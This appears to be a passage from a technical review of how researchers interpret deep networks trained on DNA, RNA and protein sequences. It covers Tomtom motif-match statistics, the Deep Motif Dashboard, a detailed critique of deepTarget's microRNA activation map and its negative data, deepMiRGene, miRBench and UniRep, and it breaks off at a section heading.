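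The program then corrects for having tried many alignments. A query of nine letters and a database motif of six can overlap at 14 offsets, or 28 with both strands. If the best of the 28 alignments has a p-value of 0.001, the p-value for the pair is 1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁸, or about 0.028. The program multiplies this by the number of motifs in the database to get an E-value, the number of equally good matches expected by chance in the whole search. Against the 1,019 vertebrate profiles, the E-value would be about 28, so the match would not be significant. For an E-value of 0.1, the best alignment would need a p-value of about 3.5 in a million.

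Gupta and colleagues tested Tomtom's p-values by shuffling the columns of 292 known motifs and searching with them 1,000 times. Such p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they rarely strayed from this by more than a factor of two. They also searched with JASPAR motifs rebuilt from only a few binding sites. Tomtom returned the correct motif as its best match, with an E-value of at most 0.01, in 92.7% of searches when each motif was rebuilt from five sites and 99.0% when it was rebuilt from ten.

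Tomtom's p-value depends on the database searched. In a question on the program's user forum, *Does the number of query or target motifs affect the Tomtom p-value?*, Andy (2018) compared a newly found FOX-family motif with the known motifs of FOXD1 and FOXI1. Searching against those two motifs alone gave p-values of 0.043 for FOXD1 and 0.060 for FOXI1. Searching against a set of 97 motifs gave 0.0022 and 0.00017, making FOXI1 the better match. The reply explained that the chance model draws its columns from whatever motifs the user supplies, and recommended using a large database and a value corrected for multiple searches.

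Besides the E-value, Tomtom reports a q-value, which estimates the share of accepted matches that are false. According to a reply in *What should I use as a threshold of significance for q-value?*, about one accepted result in 100 is a false positive at a threshold of 0.01. The current MEME Suite manual, which covers Tomtom, gives a default cutoff of 0.5, so up to half of the matches in a default list may be false. The default settings also accept matches that overlap by only one position. DeepHistone uses a q-value cutoff of 0.05 and Koo and Eddy use an E-value cutoff of 0.1, so the share of "matched" filters is hard to compare between papers.

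All these values measure only whether the matrix is more like the database motif than a random motif would be. Tomtom's chance model does not account for how the query was made, so it does not estimate how often matrices built from random windows of the same sequences would match, which is the comparison needed to judge a network.

### The Deep Motif Dashboard

Lanchantin and colleagues used Tomtom to compare network architectures. Their Deep Motif Dashboard shows, for one transcription factor at a time, which parts of a sequence a trained classifier relies on. They applied it to the best convolutional, recurrent and hybrid models trained on their 108 ChIP-seq datasets. The datasets all come from K562, a human leukaemia cell line, and average about 31,000 training and 1,000 test sequences, half of them positive.

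The best convolutional model had three layers of 64 filters, and its last step kept each filter's highest value in the sequence. The best recurrent model had a single LSTM layer of size 32. The best hybrid fed 128 filters, each nine letters wide, into a similar LSTM.

From each of the 500 positive test sequences Lanchantin and colleagues cut out one window of nine letters, in one of three ways:

- **Saliency.** They computed how strongly a small change in each input letter would change the output, and took the nine consecutive letters with the highest total.
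- **Filter activation.** They took the window under the first-layer filter with the strongest activation. This doesn't work for a purely recurrent network, which has no filters.
- **Output score by position.** They gave a recurrent model only the first letter, then the first two, and so on up to the whole sequence, and recorded its prediction each time. The chosen window was the one with the strongest change from a negative prediction to a positive one. They repeated this from the other end of the sequence.

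A fourth method used no test sequence. It adjusted the input to the trained model to maximize the predicted probability of binding, which produced one pattern per factor.

JASPAR had motifs for 57 of the 108 datasets. For these, the table shows how many of the 500 windows, on average, matched the factor's known motif.

| | Convolutional | Recurrent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency (of 500) | 243.9 | 138.6 | 168.1 |
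| Filter activation (of 500) | 173.4 | – | 74.2 |
| Output score by position (of 500) | – | 53.5 | 113.2 |
| Optimised input (of 57 factors) | 19 | 11 | 13 |
| Mean AUC, 108 datasets | 0.902 | 0.876 | 0.925 |

The most salient window matched the right motif in almost half of the positive sequences for the convolutional model, but in only a third for the hybrid model, which predicted best.

The low figures are hard to judge because Lanchantin and colleagues do not report how many randomly chosen windows would have matched. A 101-letter sequence contains 93 windows of nine letters. If it holds one six-letter site, four of these windows contain the whole site and two more contain five of its letters. A randomly chosen window would therefore hit the site in about 4% to 6% of sequences, or 22 to 32 out of 500, not counting chance matches elsewhere. Always taking the middle nine letters might do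 better, because the sequences are centred on the ChIP-seq peaks. The recurrent model's 53.5 might therefore be only modestly better than a rule that ignores the network. Running the same search on the 500 negative test sequences would have helped estimate this lower limit. The upper limit is also unknown, since a factor can bind where its known motif is absent.

Each query in this comparison was a single window, with one letter at 100% in every column. Gupta and colleagues tested Tomtom on motifs built from at least two sites, and its success rate fell as the number of sites dropped. Lanchantin and colleagues also give no significance cutoff. If they used Tomtom's default of 0.5, which is the same in an older MEME Suite manual and the current one, some matches could be very weak.

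The output score by position measures the prediction of the whole model, so it cannot show which unit responds to a motif. The prediction changes only after the model has read the motif, so the window can fall beside the motif. Because this model averages its hidden states over all the positions it has read, the same motif moves the average more in a prefix of 20 letters than in one of 90. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the prediction turned positive near the known motif in most of the sequences they examined. This is good evidence that the model responds to something there, but the low match counts suggest that the position is approximate.

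### Why the best predictor matched fewer motifs

Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the hybrid predicts better because its filters find motifs and its LSTM learns how the motifs depend on one another. Their main example is a sequence bound by the factor NFYB that has no clear known motif. Only the hybrid classified it correctly, although the hybrid and the convolutional model both had high saliency in the same two separate regions. Lanchantin and colleagues infer that the relation between the regions matters. *Deep Learning for Genomics*, a later review, repeats the explanation as a finding from the visualisations.

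A paired test across the datasets gave a p-value of about 10⁻²², so the hybrid's better accuracy is well established. But the explanation for it rests on one sequence and on match counts that have other possible causes. The saliency counts depend on how each network combines its positions. A network that keeps only each filter's highest value passes gradient back only to the positions that supplied those values, so its saliency map is almost bound to be concentrated. A network that averages over all positions passes some gradient to each of them. The recurrent and hybrid maps would therefore tend to spread out even if the models relied on the same motifs, and a nine-letter window would catch less of the total.

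Koo and Eddy's experiments suggest a cause for the gap in the filter-activation row. They generated 25,000 random 200-letter DNA sequences and planted one to five motifs in each, drawn from the motifs of 12 transcription factors. They trained networks to identify which motifs were present. Each network had 30 first-layer filters, 19 letters wide, followed by a pooling step that kept only the highest activation in each block of positions. Koo and Eddy varied the block size and counted how many filters matched a JASPAR motif and how many matched a planted one. They also trained the networks on real ChIP-seq data for the same factors and counted matches to those factors' known motifs.

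| Pooling block (positions) | Planted data: AUC | Filters matching any JASPAR motif | Filters matching a planted motif | Real data: AUC | Filters matching a relevant motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.972 | 24.0% | 0.7% | 0.918 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 45.3% | 12.7% | 0.907 | 50.7% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 98.7% | 98.0% | 0.903 | 74.7% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 88.7% | 88.0% | 0.889 | 74.0% |

Networks in which almost no first-layer filters matched a motif predicted as well as those in which nearly all did, because later layers can assemble a motif from parts. With small pooling blocks, one filter can learn GTG and another CAC, and the second layer can distinguish CACGTG from GTGCAC by the order and spacing of their activations. Large blocks discard the order and spacing, so the first layer has to learn whole motifs. In the network with no pooling after its first layer, 84.7% of second-layer filters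 matched a planted motif, compared with 0.7% of first-layer filters.

On real data, the network with no pooling after the first layer and almost no matching filters had the highest AUC of the four, even though it had no recurrent layer. The hybrid of Lanchantin and colleagues also had no pooling between its filters and its LSTM, which could assemble partial motifs as a second convolutional layer does. A hybrid can therefore match fewer motifs and predict better without learning any long-range dependency between motifs. Their explanation may still be right, but testing it would take designed sequences in which two motifs change order and spacing while everything else stays the same. The trade-off also isn't fixed. When Koo and Eddy raised the number of filters from 30 to 120 in the network with blocks of 25 positions, its AUC on real data rose from 0.903 to 0.920.

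### Filters and recurrent units

A first-layer filter has a fixed width, and its activation depends only on the letters it covers. The researcher therefore knows which letters to cut out, gets windows that are already aligned, and can calculate the highest possible activation directly from the weights. A hidden unit in a recurrent network has none of these advantages, because its activation also depends on earlier letters and can lag behind the motif by an amount that can vary between sequences.

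Even small variations in this lag ruin the stack. If every sequence contains AGATAA, correctly cut windows give a motif of 12 bits. If half of the windows start one letter too early, the second and third columns mix A and G, the fourth and fifth mix A and T, and the total falls to about 6.5 bits. If the lag varies over five or six letters, very little information remains.

One way around this is to cut longer windows that end where the unit switches on and run a motif-discovery program such as MEME, which finds patterns shared by unaligned sequences. But MEME will find any pattern the windows share. For example, windows from GATA1 ChIP-seq peaks contain GATA sites whether or not the unit responds to them. The search should therefore include a second set of windows for comparison, taken from the same sequences where the unit is off.

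Most researchers with a hybrid network interpret the filters but not the recurrent layer. DanQ, an influential hybrid from 2015, passes DNA through 320 filters of 26 letters and then through an LSTM that reads in both directions. The usual evidence that DanQ learned biology is the number of its filters that match known motifs, which *Multimodal learning of noncoding variant effects using genome sequence and chromatin structure* puts at 169. That paper's own models, which add information about how the genome folds, had 164 to 167 matches, including two motifs that DanQ had missed. The paper credits the folding data, but match counts also vary between training runs of the same network. In Koo and Eddy's networks with blocks of four positions, the standard deviation of the match rate over five runs was 13 percentage points. The counts also don't show what the LSTM learned, though the LSTM is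 what distinguishes a hybrid from a convolutional network. Akbari Rokn Abadi, Tabatabaei and Koohi (2023) write in *KDeep* that adding LSTM layers to a convolutional network raises accuracy but makes the output harder to interpret.

Valeri, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Sequence-to-function deep learning frameworks for engineered riboregulators*, used a convolutional and a recurrent model to predict the performance of toehold switches, engineered RNA sensors that turn on when they meet a matching RNA. They drew the convolutional model's filters as logos, retrained the network 20 times and counted three-letter strings across all the resulting filters. CCC appeared almost 2.5 times as often as it would if all three-letter strings were equally likely. For the recurrent model, they changed letters in the input to see how the prediction changed and plotted the weight the model gave to each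 part of the sequence, but drew no logos of units.

### What a match leaves open

Many transcription factors have nearly the same motif, so a match often identifies only a family. Ovek Baydar and colleagues group JASPAR's 1,019 vertebrate profiles into 233 familial profiles, because factors with similar structures tend to bind similar sequences. A filter that matches the GATA1 profile may match those of the other GATA factors almost as well, and the best match can change with the database, as it did for the FOX motif.

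Current tools make such labels easy to produce. Schreiber (2025), in *Tomtom-lite*, rewrote the program to run up to 1,000 times faster and used it to label, in about 20 minutes, 634,776 stretches of DNA that a network had relied on to predict which DNA is accessible in K562 cells. PAX6 was among the 15 most frequent labels, although it is best known for its part in eye development and K562 is a leukaemia line. Some of these labels may therefore name a factor whose motif resembles the sequence but which does not act on it.

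A match can also be wrong. In Koo and Eddy's networks without pooling after the first layer, 24% of the filters matched some JASPAR motif, but fewer than 1% matched a motif in the training data. Their cutoff should have let through at most about 10% by chance. The excess probably arises because a filter that holds half of one motif can resemble part of another, and the program's model of random motifs does not account for this. Koo and Eddy conclude that comparison with a database is not a reliable test of whether a network has learned relevant motifs. Some papers still rely on it. *EPIPDLF*, which describes a model that predicts which enhancers act on which promoters, presents extensive matching with JASPAR as proof that the learned motifs are biologically significant.

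The number of filters that match a motif doesn't reliably indicate the motif's importance. In Koo and Eddy's data every motif was equally useful, but some matched several filters and others matched none. They attribute this to the random starting weights and to how hard each motif is to find. A filter that matches a motif perfectly may also have little weight in the later layers, so removing it would barely change the model's predictions.

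Filters that match no known motif are even harder to interpret. They may hold part of a motif, a motif that no database contains, or noise. For JASPAR's new deep-learning collection, Ovek Baydar and colleagues trained 1,259 networks on human ChIP-seq data, extracted the patterns that drove the predictions, and kept the 353 patterns, covering 240 transcription factors, that agreed with independent laboratory evidence. They acknowledge that they validated the patterns by matching them to existing frequency tables. Such tables treat each position as independent and leave out the surrounding sequence, limits the networks were supposed to overcome. This check protects the collection from noise, but it would also exclude a real pattern that no one has measured before. The same release includes inMOTIFin, a program that plants chosen motifs in random or user-supplied sequences, so researchers can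 measure how often their own network and cutoff produce matches to motifs that were never there.

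## A worked case: the microRNA target map of deepTarget

Unlike a motif, which has a more or less fixed sequence that a researcher can look up in a database, a microRNA's binding site consists of whatever letters pair with that particular microRNA. In *deepTarget*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network to recognise such sites and published an activation map in which one hidden unit seemed to follow the paired letters. Their paper describes the data and the network in enough detail to work out what else could have produced this pattern.

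### How a microRNA finds its target

In the cell, a microRNA sits inside a protein called Argonaute. Sammut, Zacharopoulou and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Binding Sites to Target Genes* that the protein at first exposes only selected parts of the microRNA, so some letters matter much more for binding than others. The most important stretch is the seed, letters 2 to 8 counted from the 5′ end, where biologists start when they write out an RNA. The human microRNA let-7a, for example, is UGAGGUAGUAGGUUGUAUAGUU, and its seed is GAGGUAG. Paired strands run in opposite directions, so the matching letters in a messenger RNA are CUACCUC.

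Lee and colleagues list four kinds of seed match, which differ in length and in whether the messenger RNA has an A opposite the microRNA's first letter.

| Seed match | Paired letters of the microRNA | A opposite letter 1 | Site for let-7a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6mer | 2 to 7 | not required | UACCUC |
| 7mer-A1 | 2 to 7 | yes | UACCUCA |
| 7mer-m8 | 2 to 8 | not required | CUACCUC |
| 8mer | 2 to 8 | yes | CUACCUCA |

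Such short words often occur by chance. A given six-letter word appears about once in 4,096 random letters, so about one in five random stretches of 1,000 letters contains a 6mer site for let-7a. Lee and colleagues blame this for the many false positives of earlier prediction programs.

Many real sites also lack a seed match. *miRBench* (Sammut, Gresova and colleagues, 2025) compiled three sets of human binding sites from experiments that join a microRNA to the RNA it binds and then sequence the hybrid. Only 30% to 44% of the sites had an exact seed match, and 22% to 28% had none even allowing one mismatch or bulge.

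### The network and its training data

deepTarget takes two inputs, a microRNA and a candidate target site. The candidate site is a segment of messenger RNA about as long as the microRNA, and it begins with a seed match. The network turns each letter into four numbers, which it learns during training, and then works in three stages.

First, Lee and colleagues trained two autoencoders, one for microRNAs and one for sites. An autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild its input from an internal code. In each, a recurrent encoder with 30 hidden units reads the sequence, and a recurrent decoder is trained to reproduce it. After training, Lee and colleagues discarded the decoders and kept the encoders.

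Second, they joined the two encoders' hidden states position by position:

hₜ = (hₜᵐⁱ, hₜᵐ)

Here hₜᵐⁱ is the state after letter *t* of the microRNA and hₜᵐ is the state after letter *t* of the site, so hₜ has 60 entries. Third, two stacked recurrent layers, with 60 and 30 units, process this combined sequence from left to right, and an output layer classifies the pair as target or non-target. Lee and colleagues then trained the whole network on labelled pairs. GRUs did slightly better than LSTMs.

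The labelled pairs came from *mirMark*, an earlier prediction program (Menor, Ching and colleagues, 2014). They include 507 pairs for which experiments had located the binding site and 2,891 for which experiments had shown only that the microRNA targets the gene. Experiments rarely establish that a microRNA does not bind a particular site, so the negative examples were artificial. To make one, a program shuffles the letters of a real microRNA until its seed matches no known microRNA's seed. It then pairs this "mock" microRNA with a well-aligned stretch of messenger RNA from the real microRNA's target gene.

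### The red box

The map shows the activations of the stacked layers for one microRNA and one site. The two RNAs run along the horizontal axis, aligned one above the other, and darker shades mean higher values. A red box marks the row of the unit that "best represents the binding site pattern". Lee and colleagues write that this unit's pattern "seems compatible with the sequence alignment results".

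The deepTarget paper concludes from this map only that analysing activation patterns may lead to new biological insight. It presents the map as an early attempt to open up a kind of model that biomedical researchers tend to distrust, and suggests comparing the patterns of positive and negative pairs as a next step. This is a reasonable use of one picture, but the paper makes stronger claims elsewhere. In the introduction, it reports that meaningful patterns appeared at the positions of the real binding sites, and in the methods section it cites the map as showing that the network can detect binding sites without any alignment. These claims need more support, because at least two features of the input could produce the same picture even if the network did not detect pairing.

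### Every seed match is in the same place

Lee and colleagues define a candidate site as a segment with its seed match "at the head", and the seed is also at the head of the microRNA. The paired seed letters therefore fall in roughly the first eight columns of every map, so a unit that responds only to column number will always line up with them.

Recurrent networks can easily produce such a unit. Their state starts at zero, which makes the first letter easy to tell from later ones. A unit that jumps to 1 at the first letter and then decays at the same rate as the motif detector described earlier has a dark band from column 1 to column 7, the width of a seed. The encoders also start from zeros, so the stacked layers receive unusual input over the first few columns even if their own units don't behave this way.

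This problem is smaller in the ChIP-seq data that Lanchantin and colleagues used, because a GATA site can fall at various positions near the middle of the sequence. A unit that responded only to position would miss many of these sites, whereas in deepTarget's data it would never miss a seed match.

Position explains less outside the seed, because only some sites also pair with the microRNA at letters 13 to 16, and mismatches fall in different places. If the boxed unit's activation followed this pairing across many sites, a fixed response to column number could not explain it, but one map cannot show whether it does.

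The claim of detection without alignment is true only of the network itself, because the program that prepares its input has already found the seed match and placed it at the start.

### Two strands side by side

Column *t* of the combined input describes letter *t* of the microRNA and letter *t* of the site. Whether those two letters pair in the cell depends on the direction the site is written in, and Lee and colleagues do not specify it. The table shows the first eight columns for let-7a and its 8mer site.

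| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| let-7a | U | G | A | G | G | U | A | G |
| Site written 3′ to 5′ | A | C | U | C | C | A | U | C |
| Site written 5′ to 3′ | C | U | A | C | C | U | C | A |

If the site is written 3′ to 5′, each column holds two letters that pair, and the stacked layers can check the pairing column by column. If it is written 5′ to 3′, as RNA usually is, only columns 4 and 5 hold standard pairs. The microRNA's second letter then pairs with the site letter in column 7, so the network would have to store one of them for five steps.

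The second arrangement also leaves out the letters that could pair with the microRNA outside its seed. The seed pairs with the 3′ end of a binding site, so a segment that starts with the seed match and continues towards the 3′ end runs past the end of the site.

A dark band over the first eight columns would look the same in both arrangements, because the seed and its match fill those columns either way. The aligned letters drawn under the map also make it harder to read, because the network's columns contain no gaps. If the alignment has a bulge in one strand, the drawn pairs don't line up with the network's columns from that point on.

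### What the mock microRNAs reward

A seed detector would have helped deepTarget little in training. Lee and colleagues cut every candidate site around a seed match and dropped the mock pairs that had none, so a unit that simply detected a seed match would be active for targets and non-targets alike. The type of match could help separate them, since an 8mer may be more common among real targets than a 6mer, but this is a finer distinction than the one the red box suggests.

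The microRNA's identity, by contrast, separates the two classes almost completely. No mock microRNA shares a seed with a real one. A network could learn the seeds of the real microRNAs in its training data and classify everything else as a non-target, without comparing the two strands. It could do this from the messenger RNA alone, because the site begins with the complement of the seed.

Sammut and colleagues tested a similar shortcut in *miRBench*. They trained a decision tree on counts of three-letter strings in the microRNA, without the binding site, so it could not learn anything about pairing. Its average precision, which measures how well a model ranks positives ahead of negatives, was about 0.75 on one widely used dataset and 0.85 on another. Random guessing scores about 0.5 when the classes are equally large.

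They trace this to a common way of making negatives, which pairs each binding site with a random microRNA. A few microRNAs account for many of the known sites, so they are common among the positives and rare among the negatives. deepTarget's negatives use mock microRNAs instead, which makes the imbalance complete because a mock sequence never occurs among the positives. Training the same tree on deepTarget's microRNAs would show how well this shortcut works on its data.

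Cohen-Davidi and Veksler-Lublinsky (2024), in *Benchmarking the negatives*, kept one set of 3,517 human positives and varied the negatives. Their classifier reached an accuracy of 0.81 with mock microRNAs and 0.93 with real microRNAs paired with targets shuffled letter by letter. Accuracy fell to between 0.74 and 0.80 when the shuffling preserved the frequencies of neighbouring letter pairs, so the classifier had partly relied on the unnatural pairs that letter-by-letter shuffling creates. It used 500 calculated features, such as pairing energy and the number of mismatches, which gave it less opportunity than deepTarget to memorise real seeds. This may explain part of the gap between its 0.81 and the 0.96 that Lee and colleagues report, though the positives also differ.

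Menor and colleagues had defended mock microRNAs with an experiment. They compared two kinds of negatives, mock pairs and pairs of real microRNAs with genes that no experiment had identified as their targets, in all four combinations of training and test data. Predictions were best when both training and testing used mock pairs, and Lee and colleagues cite this result in support of their negatives. But predictions also improve when negatives are easier to distinguish from real targets, so the experiment does not show that mock pairs are a good stand-in for real non-targets.

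### The reported accuracy

The performance figures matter for the map because a unit in a poor model is less likely to reflect biology. For deepTarget, Lee and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.9389, the share of true targets that the model finds, and a specificity of 0.9706, the share of non-targets that it rejects. They also report a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8848, the share of predicted targets that are real. These three numbers fix the proportion of positives in the test data, *p*:

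PPV = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Solving for *p* gives 0.19, but according to the text, the data contained 4,735 positive and 1,225 negative pairs, which is 79% positives. With that mix, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 0.99, and the share of predicted non-targets that are truly non-targets would be 0.80 instead of the reported 0.98. Swapping the two counts gives 21% positives, which roughly fits. The counts may be swapped in the paper, or the table and the text may describe different data.

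The rows for the other programs imply about 48% positives, which matches the 2,891 positives among the 6,024 gene-level pairs. So deepTarget and its competitors appear to have been tested on different sets. This affects the paper's main result, an F-measure more than 25% higher than that of the best alternative, because the F-measure depends on the proportion of positives. The row for MBSTAR also contains an error. It lists a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5308 each and an accuracy of 0.5805, although accuracy must lie between the other two.

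With 48% positives, deepTarget's sensitivity and specificity would give an F-measure of 0.95 instead of 0.91, so the mismatch does not inflate its score. But the comparison favours deepTarget in another way. Lee and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the pairs and testing on the rest, so deepTarget was trained on mock microRNAs and the older programs were not. They also don't report keeping each microRNA's pairs in a single fold. Without that precaution, the same real microRNA can appear in both the training and test data.

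Lee and colleagues also tried different numbers of layers and different rates of dropout, which switches off random units during training, and got accuracies of 0.79 to 0.84. When they compared GRU with LSTM units, the GRU network reached a median accuracy of 0.875. All these figures are well below 0.96, probably because the experiments used the 1,014 site-level pairs, half of them mock. Lee and colleagues do not say which of these models produced the map.

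### Moving and breaking the seed

Changing the input would show what the boxed unit responds to. The table gives the expected result of three changes for a unit that responds to position, one that responds to particular letters in the site, and one that responds to pairing.

| Change to the input | Unit follows position | Unit follows letters | Unit follows pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put five random letters in front of both RNAs | Band stays | Band moves by five | Band moves by five |
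| Change one letter of the site's seed match | Band stays | Band fades | Band fades |
| Also change the microRNA so that the pair is restored | Band stays | Band remains faded | Band returns |

The last change is the most informative. If let-7a's fourth letter is G and the site has an A where the matching C should be, changing the G to U restores the pairing with different letters, but it would not restore the activation of a unit that had memorised let-7a's site.

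Negative results would need careful interpretation, because the network was trained only on sites with the seed match at the head and may respond erratically to everything after a shift, including real pairing. Retraining it on sites cut at random offsets would remove this problem, and would also remove the advantage of the unit that follows position.

The experiments should cover all 507 located sites. The paper does not report how often the boxed unit matches the alignment, or compare it with random rows or shuffled pairs. When a unit is chosen by eye from the 90 in the two stacked layers, a good-looking row is likely even by chance. It would be fairer to choose the unit using half of the sites and measure its fit on the other half. Even if the unit fit well there, an ablation would be needed to show that the predictions depend on it.

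### Attention weights in deepMiRGene

Some of the same researchers then examined attention weights instead of single units. Park, Min and colleagues (2017) introduced deepMiRGene in *Deep Recurrent Neural Network-Based Identification of Precursor microRNAs*. It predicts whether a given RNA is a microRNA precursor, whereas deepTarget predicts microRNA targets. A precursor is an RNA about 80 letters long that folds back on itself into a hairpin, and the cell cuts the microRNA out of it.

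Its input combines each letter with a symbol for the predicted folding. An opening bracket marks a letter that pairs with a later one, a closing bracket marks its partner, and other symbols mark unpaired letters. Two LSTM layers, with 20 and 10 units, process this string. The network then computes a positive attention weight for each position, with the weights summing to 1, and multiplies the hidden state there by that weight. Three further layers turn the scaled states into a prediction.

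To draw their map, Park and colleagues averaged the scaled states over all positions, which gave ten numbers. They then multiplied the state at each position by these ten numbers and added up the products to get one value per position. Each row of the heat map is therefore a sequence instead of a hidden unit. They stretched all sequences to the same length and drew separate maps for predicted precursors and predicted non-precursors. The two maps differed most between 10% and 50% of the length, a region marked with a red box. Park and colleagues note that this region, the first arm of the hairpin, coincides with the location of a mature microRNA.

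This design is better than a single row from a single pair because it covers many sequences, shows both classes and does not depend on a hand-picked unit. But the map is only loosely connected to the prediction. Park and colleagues adapted a technique from image networks that weights each channel by its contribution to the class. Their version uses the average activations as weights, so the three layers that make the decision are not used to compute the map. A position scores highly if its state resembles the average state of the sequence, whether or not the prediction depends on that position.

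The location of the red box also has a simpler explanation. The first arm of a hairpin is where the brackets open, and recurrent networks readily learn to track open brackets, as the text models showed. With the folding symbols alone, deepMiRGene had an F-score of 0.795, compared with 0.649 for the letters alone and 0.839 for both. The network therefore relied heavily on the folding, so the first arm could stand out even if the mature microRNA made no difference. The mature microRNA is also not always on the first arm, because a precursor can yield one from either arm. In the paper's example, the precursor of human miR-1, the sequence that cells mainly use is on the second arm, at about 65% to 94% of the length.

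NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, published its three reviews. One reviewer called the section on the maps interesting but poorly developed, because it seemed only to confirm what the researchers would already have guessed. A second asked whether the network had classified the chosen examples correctly and what the negative predictions had in common. This reviewer also wanted test sequences whose structures differed from those in the training set. The third suspected that the final architecture had been cherry-picked from the many tried.

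Bell and Hendrix (2022), in *Predicting Drosha and Dicer Cleavage Sites with DeepMirCut*, used a more direct method on a similar network, a bidirectional LSTM that predicts where the enzymes Drosha and Dicer cut the precursor. They changed the letters around each cut in their 491 test sequences and averaged the effect on the model's score. A G just before and a U just after Dicer's cut on the second arm raised the score, and the reverse order lowered it. They did the same with the folding symbols, using paired statistical tests corrected for multiple comparisons. These results describe what the whole model responds to, without relying on any reading of its hidden units.

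### Corrected benchmarks

Research on microRNA targets has since focused on the data. In *miRBench*, Sammut and colleagues removed the imbalance by pairing microRNAs with sites from other families, so that every microRNA family had as many negatives as positives. The decision tree given only the microRNA then scored 0.39. It fell below chance because the test set came from a single chromosome, so a microRNA with slightly more positives in training has slightly fewer in the test set.

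Several published models scored lower on the corrected data. A convolutional network trained on the original version fell from 0.89 to 0.77. RNAcofold, which calculates the pairing energy of two RNAs without learning from training data, fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. When Sammut and colleagues retrained the convolutional network on corrected data, it reached 0.86 on the same test, so the bias had also limited what it learned. The bias is easy to introduce by accident. According to the data page, *miRBench datasets*, earlier versions of the group's own datasets had an imbalance between microRNA families. Other groups now use the corrected sets as an independent test, including for *MiRformer*, a Transformer-based predictor.

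These benchmarks have limits too. Their negatives are pairs that experiments did not recover, and some of those pairs may bind. Their sites are about 50 letters long, and the seed match need not be at the start of the site.

Newer models also avoid the side-by-side input. *miRBind2 enables sequence-only prediction of miRNA binding and transcript repression*, by Čechák, Tzimotoudis and colleagues, describes a small convolutional network with no hidden state. Its input is a 28 by 50 grid that pairs every letter of the microRNA with every letter of the site, and each cell records which two letters meet there. Paired stretches form diagonals wherever they occur, so the network doesn't need to store one strand while processing the other. Its average precision on the four *miRBench* test sets is 0.83 to 0.86.

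A web tool draws a map for each prediction, with a score for every pair of letters. The scores come from the model's output and its gradients, so they measure influence on the prediction, unlike the activations in deepTarget's map. The map also shows which letter of the microRNA goes with which letter of the site. Čechák and colleagues offer these maps for visual inspection and do not report how often the maps agree with known pairing.

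Even an accurate model of binding is little help in predicting what happens to the gene. In their 2026 review, Sammut and colleagues argue that binding and repression are separate prediction problems, because a seed match is neither sufficient nor necessary for a microRNA to reduce a gene's output. Čechák and colleagues adapted their binding model to predict how much each messenger RNA's level changes when researchers add a microRNA to cells. Its predictions were better than those of TargetScan, a long-established program, but had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured changes and explained about 7% of their variation.

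## A single unit that follows protein helices and sheets

deepTarget learned from labelled pairs, whereas the best-known example of a readable unit in a protein model comes from a network trained without labels. In *Unified rational protein engineering with sequence-only deep representation learning* (2019), Alley, Khimulya and colleagues report that one hidden unit in their network, UniRep, tended to be high in helices and low in sheets, although the network had learned only to predict the next amino acid.

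Helices and sheets are the most common regular shapes in a folded protein, and their pattern along the chain is called its secondary structure. In an alpha helix, the chain coils like a spring, with one turn about every 3.6 amino acids. In a beta sheet, stretched-out segments called strands lie side by side. Researchers label helices and strands using a protein's measured three-dimensional structure, and can then compare those labels with a row of an activation map.

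LSTMs had been used on proteins before UniRep. In *Fast model-based protein homology detection without alignment* (2007), Hochreiter, Heusel and Obermayer trained them to decide whether a protein belongs to a given superfamily, a group with a common ancestor whose sequences may no longer look alike. They also trained LSTMs on 15 classes from PROSITE, a database of protein motifs, and compared the patterns the networks extracted with the known motif for each class. The patterns matched the known motif in 8 classes. In the other 7, the networks found different patterns, which on average classified better than the known motifs. Unlike UniRep, these networks were trained with labels, but the result covers every class tested, whereas the UniRep result concerns one unit out of 1,900.

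### UniRep and the sentiment neuron

UniRep is a multiplicative LSTM (mLSTM) with a single layer of 1,900 hidden units and about 18 million weights. Alley and colleagues trained it on about 24 million sequences from UniRef50, which keeps one protein from each group of similar ones so that no two share more than half their letters. One pass through the data took about three and a half weeks on four graphics processors.

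An mLSTM differs from an ordinary LSTM in one step. Before it computes its gates, it combines the current letter with the previous hidden state, as the equations in *iBitter-HF*, a recent predictor of bitter-tasting peptides that uses UniRep, set out:

mₜ = (Wₘ xₜ) ⊙ (Uₘ hₜ₋₁)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gates then use mₜ where an ordinary LSTM uses hₜ₋₁, so the current letter rescales the influence of the earlier state. For example, if an entry of Wₘ xₜ is close to zero for proline, the matching part of the earlier state has almost no effect on the gates when the network reads a proline.

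To describe a whole protein, Alley and colleagues averaged each unit's activation over all positions, which gives 1,900 numbers for a protein of any length. They trained simple models on these vectors to predict properties such as stability. For designed mini-proteins, an extended version of the vector ranked stability better than Rosetta, a standard physics-based program (rank correlation 0.59 against 0.42). Alley and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because Rosetta cannot learn from the measured stabilities. These results do not depend on whether any single unit can be interpreted.

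The architecture came from work on text. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an mLSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews. One unit, which became known as the sentiment neuron, tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A cutoff on this unit alone classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

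Radford and colleagues call it an open question why the network put sentiment in one unit. They suggest that sentiment helps to predict the next character, and that the gates of an LSTM may favour storing it in one unit because they act on each entry separately. One gate value can keep or erase a quantity stored in a single cell, whereas fifty gate values have to change together if the quantity is spread over fifty cells. UniRep has the same gates, and secondary structure could help it predict the next amino acid, because helices and sheets favour different amino acids.

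Other units may hold the same information as a readable unit. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the sentiment neuron and found that a classifier trained on the remaining units did almost as well, and sometimes better. A classifier given 100 randomly chosen units outperformed the sentiment neuron alone. Alley and colleagues likewise thought it likely that several UniRep units encoded the same property, since nothing in training discouraged this.

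### Unit 341

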